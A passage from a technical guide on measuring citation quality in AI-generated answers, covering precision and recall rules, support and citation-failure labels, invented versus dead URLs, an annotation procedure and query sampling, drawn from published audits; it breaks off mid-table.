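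A month later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automated both measures. It replaced annotators with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. For recall, ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses the model to test whether the sentence follows from them. For precision, the sentence must first pass that test, and then ALCE checks each citation. A citation fails as irrelevant if it does not support the sentence by itself *and* the remaining citations still support the sentence.

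Neither scheme gives a sentence any recall credit for partial support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe a weighted form, in which full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0:

weighted precision = sum of the scores of all citation pairs ÷ number of citation pairs

weighted recall = sum of the scores of all statements ÷ number of statements

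An uncited statement scores 0 for recall and isn't counted in precision. To save money, the TREC assessors judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, so recall and precision are equal whenever every sentence has a citation.

How partial support is counted can determine whether two systems look different. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. The quotes fully supported 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 75.6% of GPT-5.4's. If partial support counts as success, the figures are 97.7% and 98.3%. If it gets half credit, they are about 67% and 87%. The strict figure is the most useful for finding failures, and the gap between it and the lenient figure is the share of claims that were only partially supported.

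Evaluators don't always define precision and recall in the same way. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) counts a partly supporting citation as a success for precision, but counts only full support for recall. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) defines precision as the share of cited sources that appear on a reference list of correct sources, and recall as the share of that list that the answer cites. When Chaganti gave a small model only papers from the list, precision was 1.00 by construction. But when the model saw only 400 characters of each paper, the cited papers supported only 37% of the claims that cited them.

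### The museum answer under different rules

The museum answer has four citation pairs. One has full support (the opening date), two arguably have partial support (the visitor figure and free Sundays), and one has a dead link. The evaluator can count the dead link as a failure or exclude it, and can keep or exclude the opinion that the museum is worth half a day.

| Measure | Credit for partial support | Counting rule | Result |
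|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | None | Dead link is a failure | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Precision | None | Dead link excluded | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Precision | Half | Dead link is a failure | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Precision | Half | Dead link excluded | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | None | Opinion included | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Recall | None | Opinion excluded | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Recall | Half | Opinion included | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
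| Recall | Half | Opinion excluded | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |

If partial support earned full credit and the dead link were excluded, precision would be 1.00. If the evaluator counted the whole answer as one sentence under the rules of Liu and colleagues, precision and recall would both be 0. The dead link also makes recall uncertain. If the missing page supported the claim of free entry every Sunday, strict recall excluding the opinion would be 0.67 instead of 0.33.

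Whether the opinion belongs in the count depends on which claims need a citation. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt only things like questions to the user and a system's remarks about itself. This rule leaves little to the evaluator's judgement, but it penalises an answer for not citing trivial facts. Xu and colleagues extract only factual claims, as do Metropolitansky and Larson, so a recommendation like the half-day visit would probably not be counted.

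In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses citation quality as a reward for training models, a judge decides whether each uncited claim needs a citation. The claim scores 0 for recall if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The museum's opinion would then count as a success, and strict recall would be 0.50. This seems a poor rule for monitoring, because an answer could score better by adding sentences that need no source. It is better to exclude such sentences and report how many there were.

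Evaluators also choose whether to count uncited factual claims. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports two figures: the share of claims with at least one citation that are supported, and the share of all claims that are supported. For the museum answer, these are one in three and one in four. The difference is larger when a system rarely cites sources.

### Several sources for one claim

Sometimes no single source fully supports a statement, but several do together. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. A reader who opens both pages can confirm the whole sentence, so Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation as a success if the citations together fully support the sentence and none does so alone. The table applies their rule, ALCE's rule and half credit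 to variations on this example.

| Pages cited for the sentence | Precision, Liu and colleagues | Precision, ALCE | Precision, half credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on the heart, one on cholesterol | 2 ÷ 2 | 2 ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| Two on the heart, one on cholesterol | 3 ÷ 3 | 1 ÷ 3 | 0.50 |
| Two that each cover both benefits | 2 ÷ 2 | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.00 |
| One that covers both, one on the heart only | 1 ÷ 2 | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.75 |

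If a sentence cites two pages on the heart that each support the same part of it, ALCE labels both as irrelevant because removing either one leaves the sentence supported, even though the sentence needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks this kind of partial support. Both 2023 rules accept redundant citations as long as each one supports the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues chose this deliberately because people also cite several sources for credibility, and readers may want more than one for topics like medical advice.

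Splitting the cycling sentence into two claims mostly solves the problem, but only if the evaluator knows which page belongs to which claim. If both citations are at the end of the sentence and the evaluator pairs each claim with each page, two of the four pairs fail, and precision drops to 0.50 even though the sentence is well cited. Some claims can't be split, such as "the museum has more visitors than the castle", which may need one page about each place.

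For recall, the judge should see all of a claim's sources together. The citation check in *Dr.Credit* (2026) does this and also scores each source separately, which shows both whether the claim is supported and what each citation contributes. But joint evidence needs a limit. In *CompareDR* (2026), sources can support a claim together, but the judge must not supply missing premises. That may be stricter than the test of Rashkin and colleagues, which allows some inference.

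### One citation after a paragraph

A citation at the end of a paragraph might apply to the whole paragraph or only to the last sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues set this with a parameter *k*. A citation covers up to *k* claim sentences just before it, stopping at the previous citation. Their main results use *k* = 1. If a paragraph has five claim sentences and ends with one citation to a page that supports all five, recall is 0.20 with *k* = 1 and 1.00 with *k* = 5.

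Other evaluators search more of the answer for a claim's citations. Under the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators consider citations in earlier sentences or paragraphs and in a reference list at the end. *CompareDR* treats every URL in the passage as a candidate citation for the claim, then checks whether the URL's position attributes the claim to that source.

A narrow rule penalises a normal way of writing, while a broad one can miss citations attached to the wrong claim. Amani and colleagues report results under both, which shows how much of the failure rate is due to placement. The rule also has to stay fixed during monitoring, or a change in the evaluator's settings could look like a change in the system. Even then, a provider that moves its citations from sentences to paragraph ends will appear to get worse under *k* = 1, although its sources may support the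 text as well as before.

### Citations to an exact passage

Some systems cite a particular quote or passage instead of a whole page. Readers then don't have to search the page, but the claim has less text to support it. In the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a word-for-word quote, so missing quotes explain little of its low score. The researchers then looked for better quotes in the guideline sections that each model had read. This raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4, shrinking the gap between them from 38 percentage points to 8. Most of Claude's failures therefore came from quoting too little or the wrong part.

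Smaller models are also better at citing the right document than the right passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to cite both documents and passages on biomedical questions. It scored 58 out of 100 for documents and 6 for passages. The passage score measures overlap with a reference passage, not how often the cited passage supports the claim, so it can penalise a different passage that supports the claim equally well.

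*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) concludes that the best length for a citation depends on how much text the claim relies on, and that changing the length can change which model looks better. In the museum answer, a quote of only "400,000 visitors" would leave out the year even if the page gave it in the line above. To compare a system that cites quotes with one that cites pages, an evaluator should judge both against the full page and report support from the quote alone as a separate, stricter measure.

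## Classes of support and classes of citation failure

Each citation pair needs two labels. The support label records how well the source backs the claim. The citation label records any fault in the citation itself, such as a dead link or an unsuitable page. A citation can do well on one and badly on the other, although evaluators often merge the two into one list of errors. A personal blog may give exactly the drug dose that an answer gives and still be a poor source for it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, at an address that had closed months earlier. A reader who clicked the link could not check the claim.

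### How many support labels to use

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. It is quick to apply and gives a rate directly. However, it gives the same label to claims that overstate the cited page, claims that the page never mentions and claims that the page denies. An example of overstatement is "free on Sundays" when the page says only the first Sunday of each month is free.

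*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-label scheme, which adds partial support to full support and no support. Its definitions come from the 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang. A source gives full support if it backs every detail of the statement, partial support if it backs some details while others are missing or contradicted, and no support if it backs none. In the paper's example, a statement says that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but not the location, so the support is partial.

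Their dataset has 12,681 pairs that people labelled this way: 6,616 with full support, 1,445 with partial support and 4,620 with none. With only two labels, the supported share would be 52.2% if partial support counted as unsupported, or 63.6% if it counted as supported.

This scheme still uses "no support" both for sources that contradict a claim and for sources that don't address it. The difference matters when fixing the system, because a contradicted claim suggests that the model misread or ignored the page, while a page that doesn't address the claim may just be the wrong page for a true claim. Fact-checking datasets often use three different labels (supported, refuted and no evidence), which separate these two cases but have no place for partial support. Making all of these distinctions takes at least four labels, and a fifth is useful for sources that disagree with each other.

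Even finer schemes classify the kind of mistake the writer made. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines nine kinds of error in scientific citations, including a changed number, a reversed finding, a wrong name, and an over-generalisation, such as citing a study of Twitter for a claim about all social media. Of the 1,453 labelled citations in its dataset, VeriCite, 504 are correct.

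Eight language models tried to assign the labels. They were scored out of 100 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels. The models averaged 94.5 when only the difference between correct and incorrect counted, but 53.5 with all ten labels. They were fairly good at spotting changed numbers (73 to 87) but poor at spotting over-generalisation (28 to 53) and claims that the source only partly covers (19 to 43). Sometimes a model silently corrected a wrong name before judging the citation, and so missed the error.

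The score of 94.5 probably overstates how well the models perform. Researchers created the errors by altering correct citations, and 45% of the errors had no evidence at all, which made them the easiest to detect. A monitoring programme should therefore base its main rate on a few broad labels, and have people assign finer labels to a sample of failures when the cause matters.

None of these schemes measures how much an error matters, though some reviews of human writing grade errors as major or minor. *How Are Citations Wrong?* cites one such review, which estimated that about a quarter of quotations in medical journals contained an error, with major and minor errors about equally common.

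### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues applied a five-label scheme to Google's AI Overviews. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the US across 19 topics and ran each one in a fresh browser with no history. It submitted 55,393 queries, about half of them on sports, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 (13.7%). Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries.

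The software then downloaded the cited pages and extracted the main text. It skipped YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and other social platforms, which made up about 14% of the references. For 262 pages behind paywalls, it kept only the visible part. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. This gave 98,020 labelled claims from 7,491 overviews.

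| Label | Rule | Example from the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The sources support the claim only by inference or in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (the sources give the previous year's end time and the usual length) | 4,271 | 4.4% |
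| Ambiguous | Two cited sources conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one source gives 2023, another 2024) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A source directly contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a source says it will loop around the Moon without entering orbit) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No source mentions the substance of the claim | Coachella tickets are available on AXS (the sources name other sellers) | 6,840 | 7.0% |

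The audit counts both clear and vague claims as consistent with their sources, which gives a consistency rate of 89.0%. Some vague claims would fail the "according to" test. For example, the judge's instructions pair the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera with a source that mentions "several hardware upgrades" to Apple's latest phone but not the camera. If every vague claim counted as a failure, the unsupported rate would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

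The scheme also lacks a label for a claim that is broader than its source. "Vague" covers the reverse case, where the source is broader than the claim. A judge given the claim "free on Sundays" and a page about the first Sunday of the month would have to choose between labels that don't fit.

In the audit, a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if that page was attached to a different sentence. The results therefore show how well an overview's sources together support its claims, but give little evidence of whether each citation is in the right place.

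In the median overview, 93.3% of claims were consistent with the sources. But 58% of overviews contained at least one claim that was not, and in 2.7% of overviews fewer than half of the claims were consistent. Health had the highest rate of consistent claims, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%. Counting each distinct query once, instead of every time it trended, barely changed the overall rate.

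Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the websites cited in the overviews from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the same page. The top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the cited sites. Credibility was largely unrelated to whether the sources supported the claims, so citing more credible websites would probably not remove many of the unsupported claims.

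### What "11% unsupported" includes

The audit's summary figure of 11.0% combines the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims. For 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with each other. For the other 7.0%, the judge did not find the claim in the text the software retrieved. This is weaker evidence of failure, because the claim could have been in a video, behind a paywall, or in an earlier version of the page.

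Changes to pages had a large effect on some topics. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims were consistent, mainly because many queries asked about the weather. The software often downloaded the forecast hours or days after Google had written the overview, and by then the temperatures on the page had changed. Queries about school closures had the same problem. Once these and similar queries were removed, 18 of the 19 topics had consistency rates between 85.9% and 94.8%. Some of the "incorrect" claims were forecasts that had been right when Google reported them, so the 4.1% is also somewhat too high.

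Xu and colleagues estimated how much the unread social pages could affect the unsupported rate. Of the 9,449 incorrect or omitted claims, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

That lower figure is too favorable to Google under the audit's own rules. When a readable page contradicts a claim, an unread video that supports it can only change the label from incorrect to ambiguous, and ambiguous claims still count as unsupported. Only the omitted claims could become supported. About 61.8% of those, or roughly 4,230 claims, came from overviews with a social source, and removing them gives a floor of about 6.7%. The rate could also be slightly above 11.0%, since an unread page might contradict a claim that another page supports.

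### Faults in the citation itself

The support label doesn't explain what went wrong with the citation. Seven classes cover most of the possibilities.

| Citation class | What the evaluator finds | Support label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented address | No page opens, and no web archive has a copy | Absent |
| Dead page | The page has gone, but an archive shows that it existed | Judged from an archived copy, or unverifiable |
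| Unreadable page | The page exists, but a paywall, login or block on automated visitors hides the text | Unverifiable |
| Wrong document | The page opens but is about something else | Usually absent |
| Wrong passage | The page supports the claim, but the cited passage doesn't | Full for the page, less for the passage |
| Unsuitable source | The page is a poor authority for this question | Any |
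| AI-written source | A language model wrote the page | Any |

A citation with an invented address can look like a citation to the wrong document, but the two errors have different causes. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes these errors in each field of a bibliography entry. A "fabricated" value, such as a page number with no source anywhere, suggests that the model made it up. A "substituted" value belongs to a different real paper, which suggests that the system retrieved the wrong record.

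The boundary between a wrong document and partial support is less clear. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, labels 28.1% of the citations it could evaluate as partial support and excludes them from its "wrong-paper" rate. A stricter check of 25 of these citations rejected 10, for reasons such as a study of the wrong population. If the same share of all partial-support citations were rejected, the wrong-paper rate would rise by about 11 percentage points, to roughly 25%. An answer can also cite a wrong paper and still have support from another. This was true of 73% of the answers that met the benchmark's grounding requirement despite a wrong-paper citation.

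Whether a source is suitable depends on the question, so a hobbyist's blog may be fine for a question about a recipe but unsuitable for one about a medicine. Seo and colleagues scored suitability separately from support and judged that 27.1% of citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject.

AI-written sources are a newer concern. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 distinct pages cited. The detector Pangram classified 3,056 of these, or 16%, as AI-written. The rate ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

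The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. It made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. An AI-written page can still be accurate and support the claim, so this label should not count as a support failure. It is more useful as a warning that the page may have no independent evidence behind it.

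### Telling invented addresses from dead ones

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the web addresses cited by ten systems existed, using 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports.

They first request each address and record whether it returns an error or fails to connect. They don't count a refusal of access as a failure, because sites often refuse automated visitors while letting people in. They then look up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page existed and the link has since stopped working; if it has none, they classify the address as invented.

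| System | Addresses | Not working | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The ten systems invented 3.0 to 13.3% of the addresses they cited. The two research agents together invented 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. Google's agent accounted for most of that gap, since OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. The long-report format alone therefore does not explain the problem.

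The two classes suggest different repairs. About 65% of the failed addresses from OpenAI's agent were dead pages, which suggests that the agent found them through an outdated search index. None of the failed addresses from GPT-4o search preview were dead pages. It may have been generating addresses from memory, in which case a fresher index would not help.

A second test of three models used 2,177 expert questions and checked 168,021 URLs. Overall, 8.2% of the URLs did not work, with rates by field ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on healthcare questions reached 17.4%.

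The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved will count as invented. The paper describes its rates of invention as lower bounds, but this error raises them. Amani and colleagues, who used a similar method, more cautiously call such addresses "likely" invented.

Both studies keep a separate class for addresses they can't resolve because of timeouts, blocked access or server errors. When Rao and colleagues ran their checking tool, urlhealth, on the expert questions, about a fifth of distinct addresses fell into this class. They reopened 600 of these addresses in a real browser, where 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or other block, and 11% were dead. Treating every failed download as a broken citation would therefore be wrong most of the time.

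The tool also reduced the number of broken addresses when models could use it to check their own citations. On 435 questions, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10 to 20% of addresses remained unresolved.

### Counting unverifiable citations

An evaluator can leave unverifiable citations out, count them as failures, or report the range between the best and worst cases. With *S* supported, *F* failed and *U* unverifiable citations:

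rate with unverifiable citations excluded = *F* ÷ (*S* + *F*)

rate with unverifiable citations as failures = (*F* + *U*) ÷ (*S* + *F* + *U*)

lowest possible rate = *F* ÷ (*S* + *F* + *U*)

The highest possible rate counts all unverifiable citations as failures. The table applies these formulas to an invented support check and to two published results. In the GPT-5.1 row, a failure is an address that does not work, and the unverifiable items are 15,273 links to Reddit, which blocked automated checks. In the last row, an AI-written page counts as a failure.

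| Case | Excluded | Counted as failures | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: 720 supported, 80 failed, 200 unverifiable | 10.0% | 28.0% | 8.0–28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 addresses that do not work | 10.4% | 26.7% | 8.5–26.7% |
| Cited pages that are AI-written | 16.0% | 38.7% | 11.6–38.7% |

How Reddit links are counted can reverse a comparison between models. Rao and colleagues treated them as working because the ones they opened by hand worked. That put GPT-5.1 at 8.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.4%. With the Reddit links excluded, GPT-5.1 falls behind at 10.4%.

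For monitoring, excluding unverifiable citations usually gives the steadiest failure rate. Suppose 10% of readable citations fail every month, but the unverifiable share rises from 10% to 20% because more websites start blocking the evaluator. The failure rate stays at 10% if unverifiable citations are excluded, but rises from 19% to 28% if they count as failures, even though the answers are no worse.

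Excluding unread pages assumes that they fail about as often as read ones, which may not be true. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of distinct addresses, and forums blocked them most often. The evaluator should therefore publish the unverifiable share and the possible range beside the main rate. A person can also open a random sample of the unread pages. If 10 of 50 sampled pages in the invented example failed, the estimate would be 40 failures among the 200 unread pages, and the overall rate would be 12%.

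### A procedure for annotators

These steps assign both labels:

1. Save the answer and download each cited page at once, with the date. Judge support from this copy.
2. If the address returns "not found", search a web archive. If there is a copy from about the date of the answer, label the citation *dead page* and judge support from the copy. If the only copies are from other dates, label it *dead page* and *unverifiable*. If there are none, label it *likely invented* and *absent*.
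3. If a paywall, login or other block hides the page, try an ordinary browser. If the relevant text is still hidden, label the citation *unreadable page* and *unverifiable*.
4. Before reading the source, list the details it has to support: the subject, and any number, date, place or condition.
5. Compare each detail with the page. Use *full* if the page supports all of them, *contradicted* if it rules any of them out, *partial* if it supports the main point but not every detail, and *absent* otherwise.
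6. If support is absent because the page is about something else, add *wrong document*. If the page supports the claim outside the passage cited, add *wrong passage*.
7. Add *unsuitable source* or *AI-written source* where it applies, whatever the support label.
8. Combine the sources for each claim. The claim has full support if they supply every detail between them and none contradicts it. If one supports it and another contradicts it, use *conflicting*. If the readable sources neither fully support nor contradict it and another source is unreadable, use *unverifiable*.

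The unsupported rate counts claims labelled contradicted, conflicting or absent. Partial support should appear as a separate figure, so that readers who want a stricter rate can add it to the failures.

In the museum answer, "free on Sundays" cites one page that partially supports it and one dead link. If no archive has a copy of the dead page, the procedure treats that address as likely invented, and the claim keeps its partial label. If an archive shows that the page existed but has no copy from the right date, the claim is unverifiable.

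### Hard cases

The following cases are variations on the museum answer.

| Case | Claim | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | It draws 400,000 visitors a year | 400,000 visitors in 2019 | Partial |
| Changed date | It opened in 1987 | It opened in 1978 | Contradicted |
| Rounding | It had about 400,000 visitors in 2019 | 398,214 visitors in 2019 | Full |
| Two passages | It opened before the castle did | One passage dates the museum to 1987, another the castle to 1990 | Full |
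| Page edited since the answer | A ticket costs $20 | The page now gives $25, and nobody saved the old version | Unverifiable |
| Paywall | It will close in May | The visible paragraph mentions repairs, and the rest is hidden | Unverifiable |
| Loose condition | It is free on Sundays | Free on the first Sunday of each month | Partial |

A claim that leaves out a condition in the source has partial support, but the label changes if the claim substitutes something else for that condition. For example, "400,000 visitors in 2025" would count as absent from a page that covers only 2019. Human writers make similar mistakes. *How Are Citations Wrong?* describes a review that counted how many focus groups researchers typically used and recommended no particular number. The team that wrote the review later found that about half of the citing articles they checked had presented its descriptive findings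 as recommendations.

The evaluator should set a limit on rounding beforehand, such as 5%, because annotators will otherwise choose their own. The limit should not apply where a small difference changes the meaning. "More than 400,000 visitors" is false if the museum had 398,214, and a rounded drug dose may be dangerous.

Annotators can allow arithmetic and simple comparisons between passages, as long as the cited sources provide every fact. The Oscars example in the AI Overviews audit is better labelled as partial support. Adding a typical length to the start time gives a plausible finish of 10:30 p.m., but the claim was that the ceremony was *scheduled* to end then.

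When a cited page has been edited, the annotator should not use its current text to contradict an earlier answer about something that changes often, such as a price or a forecast. An archived copy from the right date shows whether the page supported the answer. If a page is behind a paywall, the visible text is enough for full support if it contains the claim. If it doesn't, the annotator should not conclude that the page fails to support the claim, which may be in the hidden part.

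A page about the first Sunday of the month partly supports the claim "free on Sundays", which leaves out which Sundays. Adding "every" changes the label to contradicted, because the page rules out "free *every* Sunday".

Two pages on the 9/11 Memorial & Museum website conflict on when New Yorkers get free admission. One lists every Sunday from 4 to 7 p.m., and the other lists the first Sunday of each month at the same hours. The weekly page still has a picture labelled "NY First Sundays", so the museum may have expanded a monthly offer, but neither page's text gives a date. An answer that says New Yorkers get in free every Sunday from 4 to 7 p.m. is fully supported if it cites the weekly page, is contradicted if it cites the monthly page, and has conflicting sources if it cites both. An answer that says only "free on Sundays" has partial support at best, because both pages limit the offer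 to New Yorkers and to three hours.

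## Building the sample of queries

A failure rate applies only to the queries it was measured on, and the same product can have very different rates on different queries. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims in Google's AI Overviews for trending searches were unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 43.3% of cited statements in answers to health questions lacked support.

Some of this gap comes from differences in method. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues considered only the pages cited for that statement, and the two teams used different judges. The questions probably contribute too. Before correction, Agnoli and colleagues' classifier labelled 47.1% of statements as supported, while Oumi had found 67% with the same classifier on its factual questions. Within the health set, the supported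 share fell from 52.2% for questions with two or three marking criteria to 46.3% for those with eight or more.

### Which answers the rate should describe

An evaluator should first decide which answers the rate will cover. It could cover all traffic, only answers with citations, or only high-stakes answers, such as those on medicine, law or money.

Sampling all traffic suits a provider that wants to know what its users receive. A rate calculated only over cited answers shows how far readers can trust the citations, but it leaves out answers that should have had citations and didn't. In the health study, 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. Much of that difference came from long questions. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

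"High-stakes" needs a written definition, because a change in the mix of questions in the group can change its error rate even if the AI system stays the same. Agnoli and colleagues put two kinds of question in their high-risk group: possible emergencies, and questions where an oversimplified answer could leave out something important. Where physicians had named a harmful or wrong claim to avoid, 13.0% of Google's overviews on emergencies made such a claim, compared with 35.4% on the other kind.

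The evaluator also has to decide whether a popular question counts once or every time someone asks it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, so an item that many people see counts for more. Counting a question every time it is asked similarly suits a measure of what users experience, while counting distinct queries suits a measure of how many kinds of question a system handles well. When Xu and colleagues counted each trending query once, the share that triggered an overview rose from 13.7% to 16.0%.

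### Where the queries come from

The *sampling frame* is the list from which an evaluator draws queries. Each common frame leaves something out.

| Frame | Example | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production logs | Conversations donated to Amani and colleagues | Real questions in real proportions | Outsiders see only what volunteers share |
| Trending searches | Xu and colleagues | Public and current | Mostly sport and entertainment |
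| Forum questions | Seo and colleagues | Real and detailed | Few easy questions |
| Benchmark questions | Agnoli and colleagues | Physicians have written a marking scheme for each one | Longer and harder than most searches |
| Adversarial questions | Questions with false premises | Finds weaknesses cheaply | Failure rate doesn't apply to normal use |

A provider can sample queries from its own logs, but outsiders need volunteers to share theirs. Amani and colleagues recruited 613 people, who donated 171,264 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In the ChatGPT data, the model ran a search for 42,273 of 690,754 replies, or about 6%, although the share rose over time. A random sample of 1,000 of those replies would include only about 60 that used search, so it is better to find all the replies that used search first and sample from them.

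Trending searches can be collected without volunteers, but 51.4% of the queries in the AI Overviews audit were about sport and only 0.5% were about health. The audit's high support rate for health is therefore based on at most 74 overviews. The mix also changes with the news. On 2 April, when the Artemis II Moon mission launched, Google showed overviews for 32.1% of the queries, more than twice the usual share.

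Seo and colleagues used questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, choosing subjects where good answers take expertise and companies have something to sell. They took 400 from each, because a proportional sample would have consisted mostly of programming questions. Their overall rate therefore gives every forum equal weight, however many people use it. Each forum question also has its own public page, which a search system may find and cite. Forums often block automated visitors, so sampling from them can increase the number of unverifiable citations.

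Benchmark questions may not resemble what people type into a search box. The median question in the health study had 31 words, and 1,445 of the questions were originally conversations. The researchers joined the user's messages from each conversation with vertical bars and sent them to Google as one query.

An adversarial set contains questions written to make the system fail, such as one asking why the museum ended free Sundays when it never did. These questions help evaluators find faults and check that a repair worked, but the failure rate depends on how hard the writer tried to cause failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about tests for harmful output, arguing that the measured rate depends on the model, the way of provoking it and the scoring rule. Evaluators should therefore report adversarial results separately.

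Queries should also go to the product that people use, because the same models may give different results through an API, a connection for software. In the donated conversations, Grok's answers cited 0.7 pages on average when it had searched, while Grok-4.3 cited 5.7 through the API. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the use of the API explains at most part of this gap.

### Recording whether the system searched

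Two systems that receive the same queries may not produce comparable sets of citations. Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat used search for only 140 of them, while the other three models each used it for between 584 and 825. A failure rate for GPT's citations would therefore cover only a small and unusual part of the list. Google also shows AI overviews far more often for questions than for other queries.

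The set of prompts that trigger a search can change even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's o4-mini ran a search for 634 of the prompts under its own instructions, but for 478 when Amani and colleagues gave it the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. If the prompts that no longer trigger a search were the easy ones, the citation failure rate would rise even though the model handled every remaining prompt as before.

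Sometimes a system doesn't search even when asked. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent four models 120 prompts asking for recommendations of estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, repeating each prompt five times. All 2,400 requests called for a web search, yet 7.4% of the replies had no citation, including 22.8% of those from OpenAI's model. Żatuchin had sent an earlier batch of 600 OpenAI requests through a part of the API that couldn't search with that model. It returned ordinary answers without an error message, and Żatuchin had to collect all 600 again. Another 140 OpenAI replies contained a question for the user, such as which Dublin they meant.

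For every query in the sample, the evaluator should record one outcome: no AI answer, an answer without a search, a search without citations, an answer with citations, or a question back to the user. The evaluator should report the share of each outcome alongside the failure rate. If the share of answers with citations falls from 60% to 40% in a month, a change in the failure rate may only mean that the system is citing sources for different questions.

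### Strata and weights

A simple random sample contains few queries of any uncommon type. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately, so they can take extra queries from a small but important stratum.

Suppose 90% of a service's traffic consists of everyday questions, 8% is about news and 2% is about medicine, with unsupported rates of 8%, 12% and 20%. If the evaluator labels the same number of claims in each stratum and pools them, the result is (8 + 12 + 20) ÷ 3 = 13.3%. This is far too high, because medical questions make up a third of the sample but a fiftieth of the traffic. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic corrects this:

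weighted rate = 0.90 × 8% + 0.08 × 12% + 0.02 × 20% = 8.6%

How the evaluator divides the labels affects precision. The table shows three ways to divide 1,200 claims, each from a different answer. Each margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points. The last column is the *effective sample size*, the number of claims a simple random sample would need to measure the overall rate about as precisely.

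| Everyday / news / medical | Margin, overall rate | Margin, medical rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
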